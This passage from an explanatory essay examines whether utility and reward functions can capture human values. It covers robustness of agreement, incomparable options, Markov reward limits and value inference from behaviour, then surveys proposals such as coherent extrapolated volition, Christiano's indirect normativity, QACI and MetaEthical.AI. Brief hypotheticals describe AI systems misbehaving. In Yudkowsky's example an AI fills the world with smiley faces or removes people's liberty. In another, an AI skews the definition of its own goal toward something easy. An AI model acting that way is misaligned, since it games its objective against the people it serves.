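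A more technical objection is that nobody could have learned anything from the proof that Church's and Turing's definitions are equivalent. The equivalence is a theorem, and standard probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1 from the outset. Lehtinen writes in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that McLoone, Orzack and Sober made this kind of objection to existing accounts of robustness in 2025. Lehtinen answers it by dropping the assumption that people already know everything that follows from their beliefs. That assumption is surely false, since logicians had to work to find out that the definitions were equivalent. Lehtinen adds that robustness can make a result more credible without making it probable.

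### Ruling out other explanations

The usual view is that two methods must differ enough for their errors to be independent before their agreement counts as evidence. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that some of the best cases in science don't meet this standard. In 1827, for example, the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains jiggle in water. He saw the same motion in the pollen of other plants, and then in powdered minerals. These experiments had nearly everything in common, so if something about the water or the way he suspended the grains had misled him once, it would probably have misled him every time.

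But each experiment differed from the earlier ones in a way that mattered. Testing other plants ruled out the unusual shape of the first plant's pollen as the cause of the motion, and testing minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter. On Schupbach's account, a new result supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis would explain it well and a rival not yet ruled out would make the opposite result likely. The methods can otherwise be very similar.

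This is useful advice for anyone who wants to know what to make of Maya and Tom. After they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.59, and the main rival explanation is that they used the same textbook. A third person who took the same course can't rule that out, and we have seen that her agreement lowers the probability to 0.55. A third person who has never seen the textbook, and works alone, has a 0.5 chance of agreeing if Maya and Tom are right and a 0.05 chance if they are wrong. If she agrees, the calculation is

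agree and right: 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.1875

agree and wrong: 0.2625 × 0.05 ≈ 0.013

and the probability rises to about 0.93. One suitable outsider is worth more than any number of people from the same course. Turing played a similar role for computability.

Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account works for experiments like Brown's but not for many cases in which models agree. A person's weight explains the number on a bathroom scale only if the scale is working. Similarly, a fact about the world can explain why several models give the same result only if the models can track that fact. When the models make incompatible assumptions, they may not all be able to track it properly.

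Harris nevertheless thinks that agreement can be evidence in such cases, and illustrates this with a murder. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw the crime, but not who. If several people name the same suspect and have not colluded, the detective has reason to suspect him, even though at most one of them knows. For example, suppose there are ten people in the room, the nine who saw nothing guess at random, and every suspect was equally likely to be guilty beforehand. If seven people name the same man, the probability that he did it is 0.7, because that is the probability that the witness is one of the seven. But if everyone in the room had promised to give the same answer, whatever they saw, the detective would learn nothing more after hearing from the first person.

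Agreement can also make a claim more secure. Staley distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security, meaning how well a claim would survive the failure of an assumption behind it. If Maya's argument for her definition assumes that one can compare different people's utilities, and Tom's argument for the same definition doesn't, then refuting that assumption leaves Tom's argument intact.

### How errors come to be shared

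The most obvious way for two people to make the same mistake is to copy from a textbook, but shared training can have the same effect even if they have never met or read each other's work. The modellers of group selection are the clearest example. People who have all learned to think of a good decision as one that maximises something may well be another.

Shared mathematics is a subtler problem. People prefer definitions that they can work with, and some wrong definitions are much easier to work with than others. Suppose one of the ten wrong definitions is so convenient that it attracts 90% of all mistakes. If Maya and Tom are both wrong, the probability that they made the same mistake is then about 0.81 instead of 0.1, and the probability that they are right, given that they agree, falls from 0.91 to

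0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25 × 0.81) ≈ 0.55.

Neither of them copied anything. Levins was guarding against something like this when he added genetics to two models that both relied on optimisation.

Knowing about an earlier proposal can make agreement with it almost inevitable. If Tom has read Maya's definition, he may treat any difference between her verdicts and his as his own mistake, and revise his definition until the difference disappears. He may do this honestly, and it may even improve his definition. But if he would have kept revising until he matched her whether or not she was right, his agreement adds no evidence. So it matters that Turing had his definition before he heard about Church's.

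Finally, people may discard the proposals that disagree. Suppose Maya's definition is the accepted one, ten other researchers each write one independently, and journals publish only definitions that match hers. If she is right, at least one of the ten will almost certainly match. If she is wrong, each has a 0.05 chance of matching, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. A reader who learns only that at least one definition matched hers should therefore put the probability that she is right at about 0.71, not 0.91. If the reader then learns that only one matched and the journals rejected the other nine, the probability drops to about 0.03. Researchers can create the same bias by abandoning drafts that give unfamiliar answers, and then nobody else will know how many there were.

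### Three conditions

Agreement between formalisations is good evidence that they are right if three conditions hold:

- Target: there is something for the formalisations to be right about, and it exists before anyone formalises it.
- Access: the people who write the formalisations can tell, at least roughly, what the target is like.
- Unshared errors: if they are wrong, they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

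Levins gives an example in which there is no target. He wanted a measure of "niche breadth", the range of conditions a species uses, and he listed some properties it should have, such as giving a score of N to a species that uses N resources equally. Two formulas had all these properties. In his data on Puerto Rican fruit flies, one formula gave *Drosophila melanogaster* a broader niche than another species, by 14.4 to 13.9, and the other reversed the order, with 10.5 to 12.0. Levins said that neither was the "true" measure, and that the choice would depend on convenience and on how well each helped biologists make predictions. Agreement on every species would have been convenient, but it would not have shown that the formulas measured the real niche breadth. Some human values may also lack a target for formalisations to match.

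Access matters because agreement between people who are guessing is not evidence that they are right, even if they guess independently. If Maya and Tom each pick at random from the example's eleven definitions, only one of which is right, they have a 1 in 121 chance of both picking the right one and a 10 in 121 chance of both picking the same wrong one. Given that they agree, the probability that they are right is 1 in 11, the same as before they agreed. The 0.91 came from assuming that each of them had a 0.5 chance of being right, which is far better than guessing. If people have little insight into what is good, agreement between their theories of it is weak evidence that those theories are right.

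One test for access is whether people's judgements about particular cases agree before they have a theory to defend, as logicians' judgements about Ackermann's function did. But the test is reliable only to the extent that the judgements are independent, and people who grew up with the same teachers, laws and stories may agree about cases for the same reasons they agree about theories.

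## Can a utility function or a reward function express what people value?

If no utility function fits a woman's preferences, ten people could each write one for her, agree on every case, and all be wrong. Even if one does fit, people still have to find it, and her behaviour may fit many others equally well.

### When neither option is better

A utility function gives every option a number, so any two options are either ranked or tied. Many philosophers doubt that values work like this. Isaiah Berlin argued in the 1950s that people have many ultimate values, such as liberty and equality, which can conflict and have no common measure. In *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2021) distinguish incommensurable values from incomparable options. For example, studying to become a lawyer and studying to become a philosopher are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other.

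Values with no common measure can still produce a complete ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what James Griffin called trumping, where any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. Someone for whom honesty trumps money can rank any two options by honesty, using money only to break ties. She prefers being honest and rich to being honest and poor, and being honest and poor to being dishonest and rich. Suppose a gamble would leave her honest and rich if she wins, and dishonest and rich if she loses. She prefers honest poverty if she has any chance of losing, and the gamble if she has none. The continuity axiom requires some chance of losing at which she is indifferent between the two. There isn't one, so no utility function represents her preferences. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner dealt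 with preferences that violate continuity in 1953 by using several numbers instead of one.

Incomparable options raise a different problem. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and whether a career in accounting is better than one in skydiving. Each seems better in some respects, and neither seems better overall. One might conclude that they are equally good, but an argument from small improvements suggests otherwise. Suppose Leila is choosing a career:

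- Neither accounting nor skydiving is better for her.
- Accounting with a slightly higher salary is better than accounting.
- Accounting with a slightly higher salary is still not better than skydiving.

Suppose that neither accounting nor skydiving is better than the other, that better-paid accounting is better than accounting, and that better-paid accounting is still not better than skydiving. Then accounting and skydiving are not equally good, because if they were, anything better than accounting would also be better than skydiving. No utility function can represent all three claims. The first requires u(accounting) = u(skydiving) and the second requires u(better-paid accounting) > u(accounting), so u(better-paid accounting) > u(skydiving), which contradicts the third.

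One reply is that Leila has an exact ranking but doesn't know it. In that case a utility function can express her preferences, but it is difficult to find out what they are. Others reply that "better" is vague, so there may be no fact about whether the better-paid job beats skydiving. A single utility function would then still be misleading, because it would give a definite answer where there isn't one.

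Chang thinks that Leila's options are comparable and stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. *Parity of Value* (2007) illustrates her argument with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. If Talentlessi's music kept improving a little at a time, he would eventually be as good as Mozart. Chang argues that no small improvement in one respect could make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Critics object that this assumes what she needs to prove. The objection seems right, because the same form of argument fails for heaps. No single grain of sand seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet enough grains do.

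A single utility function can't represent Leila's preferences, whether her options are on a par or incomparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more serious example, in which someone must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

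### Sets of utility functions

One repair is to represent Leila's preferences with a set of utility functions. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. Suppose she cares about security and excitement, and thinks security should count for between 40% and 60% of the total. Each weight in that range gives one utility function.

| Career | Security | Excitement | Utility at 40% | Utility at 50% | Utility at 60% |
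|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Better-paid accounting | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 5.75 | 6.3 |
| Skydiving | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Outdoor teaching | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Every function ranks better-paid accounting above accounting, but the functions differ on whether either job is better than skydiving. No single function could produce this pattern. A big enough improvement would settle the comparison. If accounting scored 11 for security, for example, it would rank above skydiving at every weight in the range. Leila's preferences still satisfy transitivity and independence, because each function's ranking does, and fail only completeness.

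The set doesn't determine which career she should choose. Suppose the better-paid job is not on offer. One rule allows any career unless another scores higher on every function, which leaves all three remaining careers open. A stricter rule allows only careers that rank first on at least one function, which excludes outdoor teaching. She could also average the functions, but the average is itself a utility function, so it would rank every pair and bring back the problem she started with.

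The permissive rule also allows Leila to make a series of swaps that leaves her worse off. She could swap the better-paid accounting job for skydiving, and later swap skydiving for the ordinary accounting job, which is worse than the job she started with. She can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, so incomplete preferences need not leave her open to exploitation. But what she may choose then depends on her past choices as well as on the options in front of her.

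Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention utilities that are intervals rather than single numbers. In the simplest version, one option is better than another only if its whole interval is higher. This rule fails to rank the two accounting jobs, because their intervals, 5.0 to 6.0 and 5.2 to 6.3, overlap even though one job is plainly better. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that no interval representation of value is compatible with parity. A set of functions does better, but somebody still has to decide that the weights run from 40% to 60% rather than from 41% to 59%. People who find a single exact weight implausible may find two exact limits nearly as implausible.

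### What a reward function leaves out

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas and warns that it implicitly restricts which goals people consider. What a reward can express depends heavily on what it may take into account. A Markov reward, for example, depends only on the latest step.

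Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. In another, there are two situations and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each. Imagine a cook who serves fish or pasta at lunch and at dinner, and who only wants to avoid serving the same dish twice in a day. Let the rewards be a for fish at lunch, b for pasta at lunch, c for fish at dinner and d for pasta at dinner. The totals for a day are

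fish, then pasta: a + d

pasta, then fish: b + c

fish twice: a + c

pasta twice: b + d.

The rewards for the two varied menus add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards for the two repetitive ones. If both varied menus score 10, the repetitive ones must average 10, so at least one scores 10 or more. Therefore, no choice of rewards puts both varied menus above both repetitive ones.

A Markov reward can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth from Bowling and colleagues. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same first step to two possible futures cannot reverse the preference between them. The cook violates this axiom because she prefers pasta for dinner after a fish lunch, but fish after a pasta lunch.

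The cook's problem disappears if the description of the situation at dinner includes what she served at lunch. In general, anyone who satisfies the four original axioms has a suitable reward if it may depend on the whole history. It is the amount by which the latest step changes the utility of the history so far:

reward = u(history with the latest step) − u(history without it).

These differences add up to the utility of the whole history. The drawback is that there are so many possible histories. Choosing between two dishes at two meals a day already allows 2¹⁴, or 16,384, different weeks.

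Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that take a task and a finite environment and either produce a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists. They tried one algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tested, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them, so it may be impossible to write down a value once, as a reward, and use it everywhere.

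Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. A test that required only the best policy to be optimal would be easy to pass, because some reward makes any given policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. The ranking of the other policies matters because someone who already knew the best policy would hardly need a reward, and learning algorithms often end up with policies that are not the best.

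On this test, a single reward can replace several only if the ranking uses a weighted sum of them. Suppose a father divides his time between two children and judges the result by how well the worse-off child does. He ranks an outcome of (5, 5) above both (9, 1) and (1, 9). A weighted sum can't do this, because (5, 5) is halfway between the other two, so at least one of them must score at least as high as (5, 5).

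Caution about total reward is also hard to express with a reward function. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 or nothing, each with probability 0.5. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the first. A utility function can represent her preference, for example by taking the square root of each total, which gives about 2.24 for the first policy and an average of about 1.66 for the second. Changing the rewards can't generally reproduce this caution. Skalse and Abate proved that if each step counts for at least half as much as the one before, two reward functions that rank all conceivable histories in the same order can differ only in their zero and unit. A designer can get round this in some environments, but only if she knows their structure in detail.

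Some values concern what could happen rather than what does. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. Similarly, someone who happily stays in a room all evening is free to leave only if the door is unlocked, though her evening is the same either way. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward function can rank policies as such an instruction requires. But except in trivial cases, no single reward function does so in every environment, so the designer would have to work out which states allow a return in each new environment.

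When a reward function can't express a preference, it isn't always clear whether the problem lies with the reward function or the preference. Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as it can while expecting no more than one accident a year. It prefers plan A, with 100 deliveries and 1 expected accident, to plan B, with 120 deliveries and 1.5 expected accidents. Then suppose a coin flip will decide between the chosen plan and a very safe plan with 60 deliveries and no accidents. With A, the firm expects 80 deliveries and 0.5 accidents. With B, it expects 90 deliveries and 0.75 accidents, which is within the limit, so it prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that such constraints violate the independence axiom. One could conclude that reward functions are too limited, or that a firm that cares about accidents should not ignore them just because the expected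 number is within its limit.

These results concern one formal language. Engineers already have specialised algorithms for some tasks that involve several objectives, risk aversion or requirements about what remains possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend expressing values that extend over time in temporal logics, which are formal languages for describing the order of events.

### The same behaviour, opposite values

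Suppose that a reward function does express what someone values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could identify that function from the person's behaviour. They assumed that the observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation.

What a person does depends on what she wants and on how she goes about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part a planner, and represent it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the policy and wants to recover the reward. Consider someone who always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

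- She gives tea a reward of 1 and coffee 0, and picks the option with the highest reward.
- She gives tea a reward of −1 and coffee 0, and picks the option with the lowest reward.
- She gives both a reward of 0, and picks tea whatever the rewards are.

All three predict tea every time, so watching her for longer won't help. The same trick works for any behaviour. Given a planner p and a reward R, define the opposite planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

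(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so a person who pursues R and a person who systematically fails to pursue −R behave identically. An assistant that picked the wrong explanation would work hard to give the tea drinker the drink she likes least.

When hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Negating both the planner and the reward fits the same behaviour and adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish R from −R.

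Simplicity may even favour the wrong answer. Applying a planner to a reward gives the person's policy, so a program for the planner and reward can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But adding a few lines to a program for the policy gives an absurd explanation, such as that she has no preferences and simply follows the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. A reasonable explanation also has to contain detailed information about her biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the reasonable explanation more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture.

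Their result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation has a very short name. This exception is of little help, because someone would have to know the correct explanation to design that language.

Agreement was enough for computability because logicians wanted to know which functions are computable, and Church's and Turing's definitions pick out the same ones. The explanations of the tea drinker predict the same behaviour in every case, but they imply completely different things about what is good for her.

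### Assumptions that would help

People work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how rational they are, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. The practical question is which of these assumptions to give a program that learns from people.

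The most common choice is to assume that people are roughly rational but make random mistakes. On the standard model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility),

where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If tea has utility 1, coffee has utility 0 and β is 1, she chooses tea about 73% of the time. With β at 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing tea. Reversing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves every probability the same, so the data can't show that β is positive. Researchers have to assume it.

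It is hard to dispute that β is positive, but the assumption that mistakes are random is much more doubtful. The three-year-olds who kept pointing at the fuller tray, and so got fewer treats, were making the same mistake each time. A program that treats mistakes as random would assign a higher and higher probability to the hypothesis that the children wanted fewer treats. Researchers can add known biases to the model, but they may leave some out. They can also have the program learn people's biases along with their preferences, starting from the assumption that people are close to rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising.

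Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. This explains many apparent mistakes. Habits, for instance, save people the effort of planning. The assumption also gives a reason to put more weight on decisions people made after long deliberation. They suggest it may avoid the problem with simplicity, and it does rule out the tea drinker who aims for the drink she likes least. But it does so by assuming that people are trying to get what they want, which their behaviour alone can't establish.

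Another option is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She stays in the hand. She may want his money and be going by the probabilities, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be going by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate its chances, and whether it stayed in when it expected to win or to lose. But the engineer would still need to know what the program's variables stand for, which is far harder to establish for a brain.

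Asking people what they value also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's answers about their values changed with the order of the questions. Answers are still useful evidence, but an observer needs assumptions about people's honesty and self-knowledge to interpret them.

Two research teams that recover the same values from the same behaviour may therefore agree only because they made the same assumptions.

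### Are preferences the right starting point?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences themselves are a more basic problem than the choice of formal language. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. The ranking might reflect what someone would choose, what she likes, or what she judges to be best, and these can differ. It also leaves out her reasons, so it is a poor guide to what she would endorse in a new situation.

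Suppose someone prefers one research paper to another because it is more novel. To predict her view of a third paper, one needs to know what novelty is and compare the paper with what researchers in the field already know. Judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a utility function over a list of simple features can capture such concepts. They propose modelling decisions in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each relevant value, combines these evaluations into a ranking, and then decides. She may be unable to rank some pairs of options.

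The final ranking is still a preference ordering, so a sufficiently complicated utility function could represent it whenever it is complete. But this doesn't answer their point about new situations. Two people who rank every option so far in the same way may have different reasons for doing so, and may therefore disagree about the next option.

They also conclude that developers should not try to make AI systems satisfy anyone's preferences as such. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards for that job, and a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate those standards. This approach has clear advantages for a narrow role. A court interpreter should translate what the witness said, and can do so without a complete theory of what the witness, the judge and the public want.

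The proposal avoids some of the problems with preferences, but it still needs a specification. Like "fairness", "translate faithfully" is an informal notion, and people who try to formalise it may disagree. A good assistant also needs to know something about what a client wants, which brings back the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour. Even a perfect specification of an interpreter's duties would describe little of what people value in general.

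### Utility functions as approximations

The best defence of utility functions is that they can be useful without being exactly right. For example, if Leila uses only the function that gives security a weight of 50%, she never goes against a preference shared by every function in the set, because that function is one of them. It only adds rankings where she had none, such as better-paid accounting above skydiving. This may do little harm if she has to choose anyway, but it is more objectionable if someone else uses the function to choose for her.

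Utility functions are also compact and, unlike a list of the preferences someone has expressed so far, they can give guidance about new options. Despite their criticisms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utility functions are useful partly because they are compact, and that any replacement should be compact too. They also describe the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences as wildly successful in economics. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inferring preferences from choices is often a reasonable approximation. Bowling and colleagues point out that people can have consistent goals and pursue them badly, so a utility function may still fit someone's goals even when their choices are irrational.

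How much harm an approximation does depends on what people use it for. Skalse and Abate leave open how bad the results can be when a single reward stands in for several objectives. The example of the father with two children shows that they can be very bad. Suppose he has ten hours, and each hour does 1.1 units of good for the first child or 1 unit for the second. He approximates his values by adding the two amounts. This works well enough for many everyday choices, since an extra hour for either child raises the total and neither child loses anything. But if he divides his time to get the highest total, he will give all ten hours to the first child, because that gives 11, while five hours each gives 5.5 + 5 = 10.5. By his own standard, giving the second child nothing is the worst thing he could do.

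## What complete specifications have been proposed, and do they agree?

The philosopher William Frankena listed the things that people value for their own sake. His list begins with life, consciousness, activity, health and strength, followed by various kinds of pleasure and happiness, and then another 25 items. The list is still certainly incomplete, according to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment.

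Many AI researchers conclude that human values have no short description. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* claims that they have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that the shortest computer program that describes them is long. Arbital's *Complexity of value* denies that Frankena's list would fit into one page of Python code. The difficulty is partly the number of items, but many of them also seem to lack a simple definition that separates the valuable kind from a worthless imitation. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warned that an AI system trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

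He also imagined that human psychology has 245 separate drives and that a designer copies ten of them into a machine. Even if the ten copies were perfect, the machine would disregard the other 235. It might, for instance, keep people from harm by taking away their liberty.

The thesis is plausible but unproven, and Arbital concedes that nobody can prove it without first settling what makes something valuable. Someone who now cares about thirty things might decide, after years of thought, that they all matter only because they make people happy. Her considered values would then be much simpler than her present ones.

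If values are too complicated to write down, one can try to define them indirectly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* starts from the admission that a person's utility function probably has no simple specification, and that he wouldn't know it if it had one. He might therefore define the utility of a possible world w as

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

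This leaves values as complex as before, but a person's brain now supplies the complexity that the definition would otherwise have to contain. The designer only has to describe good reflection, which may take a few pages.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. An AI system would start from a detailed model of Fred's brain and work out what he would want if he were different in four ways:

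- He knows more, such as which box holds the diamond.
- He thinks faster, and so notices better ways of getting what he is after.
- He is more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that this is to protect others, but really he just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the plan is not part of his volition.
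- He has grown up further together with other people. The system would estimate how people would influence one another, rather than what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

The system would do this for everyone alive and then look for agreement. It would give less weight to an extrapolated wish that it can't predict (spread), that contradicts itself (muddle), or that would be hard to explain to the person as they are now (distance). Fred's wishes are muddled, for example, if he would refuse a banana when given one but complain when not given one.

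Wishes cohere when many people strongly share them, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly oppose them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should shut down safely.

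This is only a plan for a formal specification. Yudkowsky describes the step from Fred's brain to his volition as "something complicated", calls spread, muddle and distance ad hoc, and gives no formula for weighing them. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided that he had described a pleasant world to live in when he should have described a procedure that asks people what they want to replace it with. In his revised view, the output could be a constitution, a different program, or a decision to switch the system off, instead of a ranking of outcomes.

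The later account on Arbital is based on what people would want if they knew everything the AI system knew, could consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and more self-control. Unlike the original, its summary includes nothing like growing up together. The two versions could therefore give different results for someone whose views would change only through years of living with other people.

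Arbital also addresses the worry that people's extrapolated wishes won't agree. If people agree that they don't want a machine to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, the system should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. If they seem to agree on nothing, the designers have probably picked a silly way to extrapolate and should reconsider it. But they can't do this very often, because if a dozen versions fail and the thirteenth looks fine, it is probably the first one whose remaining flaws are hidden.

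How the system weighs people against each other matters a great deal. Arbital suggests a method of Nick Bostrom's, in which delegates bargain and can spend most of their influence on the decisions they care about most. A small group that cares strongly about animals could then protect them. In Bostrom's original version, if the delegates fail to agree, a randomly chosen one becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what happens if 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 to each of the others, an empty future is worth 0, and the outcome the 1% want is worth −100. Without a deal, the others can expect

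0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to hand over the entire future in exchange for a promise not to hurt them. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted that this is a decisive reason not to use random dictatorship as the fallback. He added that people of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement coherent extrapolated volition anyway.

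Who is included also matters. Arbital defends counting only the people alive now, because this boundary is simple and includes everyone who could object, and because the extrapolated people can still decide to protect animals or honour the dead. A commenter on the page seems right to reply that one could just as well count everyone who has ever lived, or future generations, or weight people by their current influence, and that none of these options stands out.

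Arbital itself departs from equal weights in one case. If 90% of people, even after reflection, would happily own artificial people as slaves, Arbital proposes letting the extrapolated wishes of the system's builders veto the result. The system would then run again without the parts of people's minds that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power to. This seems humane, but adding the veto changes the specification.

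### Idealised reflection as a piece of code

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make precise what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means specifying what is good indirectly. He claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

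The definition starts from a mathematical model of a real person's brain. It places the simulated person in an imaginary environment with practically unlimited time and computing power, where she can study, consult copies of herself and build whatever tools she needs. The evaluation she finally produces is the utility. The whole definition is a program that would output a number if it ran for long enough. No one could ever run it that long, so an AI system would have to reason about what the number is likely to be, just as a mathematician can know a lot about a number without calculating all its digits.

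One objection is that the simulated person may try to predict what the AI system will do with her answer. The system's behaviour could then influence the definition of its own goal, and might push that goal towards something easy to achieve. A possible reply is to let no information into the simulation, and to have her avoid running such a system until she understands how to do so safely. This would help, but it relies on her good judgement, which the definition assumes but can't guarantee.

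Christiano later named two faults himself. A machine that is good at acquiring power may not be good at reasoning about such an abstract definition. And people in the imaginary environment would live very differently from anyone in the real world, so they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

He therefore proposed a second definition, based on predictions about people who live in the real world with an AI system to protect them. Each person evaluates her own future and can delegate to a later person in a better position to judge, who can delegate in turn, forming a chain. Questions about such people should be easier for an AI system to answer, because it has to predict ordinary human behaviour anyway. But Christiano also saw that if the people at the end of the chain realise something went wrong earlier, they may not want to say so, because they would not exist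 in a corrected history.

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, closely resembles the 2012 definition. A real person receives a computer file of random data, which stands for a question, and has a fixed period, such as a day, to write an answer. The answer to any other question is defined as what she would have written if the file had contained that question instead. Since a question can include an earlier answer, a chain of these periods can add up to centuries of reflection, though no simulated person lives through more than one period. The last answer determines the utility function. A precise definition has to locate the file and the answer inside a mathematical model of the entire physical world, which is hard.

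A person in Leake's chain depends on notes from her predecessor. Notes were enough for the person in Turing's argument, who was calculating by rote. But someone who realises she has been unfair to her sister may not be able to write a note that would have convinced her that morning.

### Reading values from a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI (2019) goes furthest towards an actual program. Ku wrote it in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory. In her introduction to it, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she acknowledges the influence of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. She assumes that the program has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult brain whose values are to count.

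The program first looks for a decision algorithm that each brain carries out, described in terms of beliefs and preferences rather than physical causes. The algorithm must match the brain's causal structure, describe the person's behaviour compactly, and make her as rational as the other two requirements allow. The program then works out what her thoughts refer to. Sense data refer to themselves, and logical and causal combinations of them refer to everything else.

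Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a woman's behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether she wants tea or wants coffee and always chooses badly. Ku distinguishes the two cases by having her program examine the brain and by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. That normative assumption is reasonable, but the program doesn't derive it from the brain.

Ku idealises a person's values using that person's own standards for what to value and how to decide. For example, someone may think she shouldn't care less about people just because they live far away. The program simulates many ways her life could continue, giving more weight to those in which her values come to satisfy her standards and less to those in which they change for unrelated reasons, such as noise, bias or mere association. Her rational utility function is the weighted average of her values across these continuations.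 Finally, the program works out a compromise between everyone's functions.

Critics asked how the program could separate a distortion from a real change of mind, since the same tendency may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku replied that a change is a distortion if it doesn't come from satisfying the person's own standards. This definition is clear, but it assumes that people have fairly definite standards. Another critic suspected that people's moral views depend less on such standards than on their surroundings and how they compete for status.

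A third criticism was that Ku's first version couldn't handle uncertain outcomes. It combined people's rankings of outcomes into a single ranking, but as von Neumann and Morgenstern knew, a ranking isn't enough to choose between a middling outcome and a coin flip between the best and the worst. Ku agreed that her functions would have to cover lotteries over outcomes too.

Such mistakes are hard to find by running the program, because no computer could run it. Ku reported automated tests for about 42% of its procedures, mostly the easier ones. She knew of only one part uncomputable in principle, the measure of how compact a description is, and thought a finite approximation could replace it.

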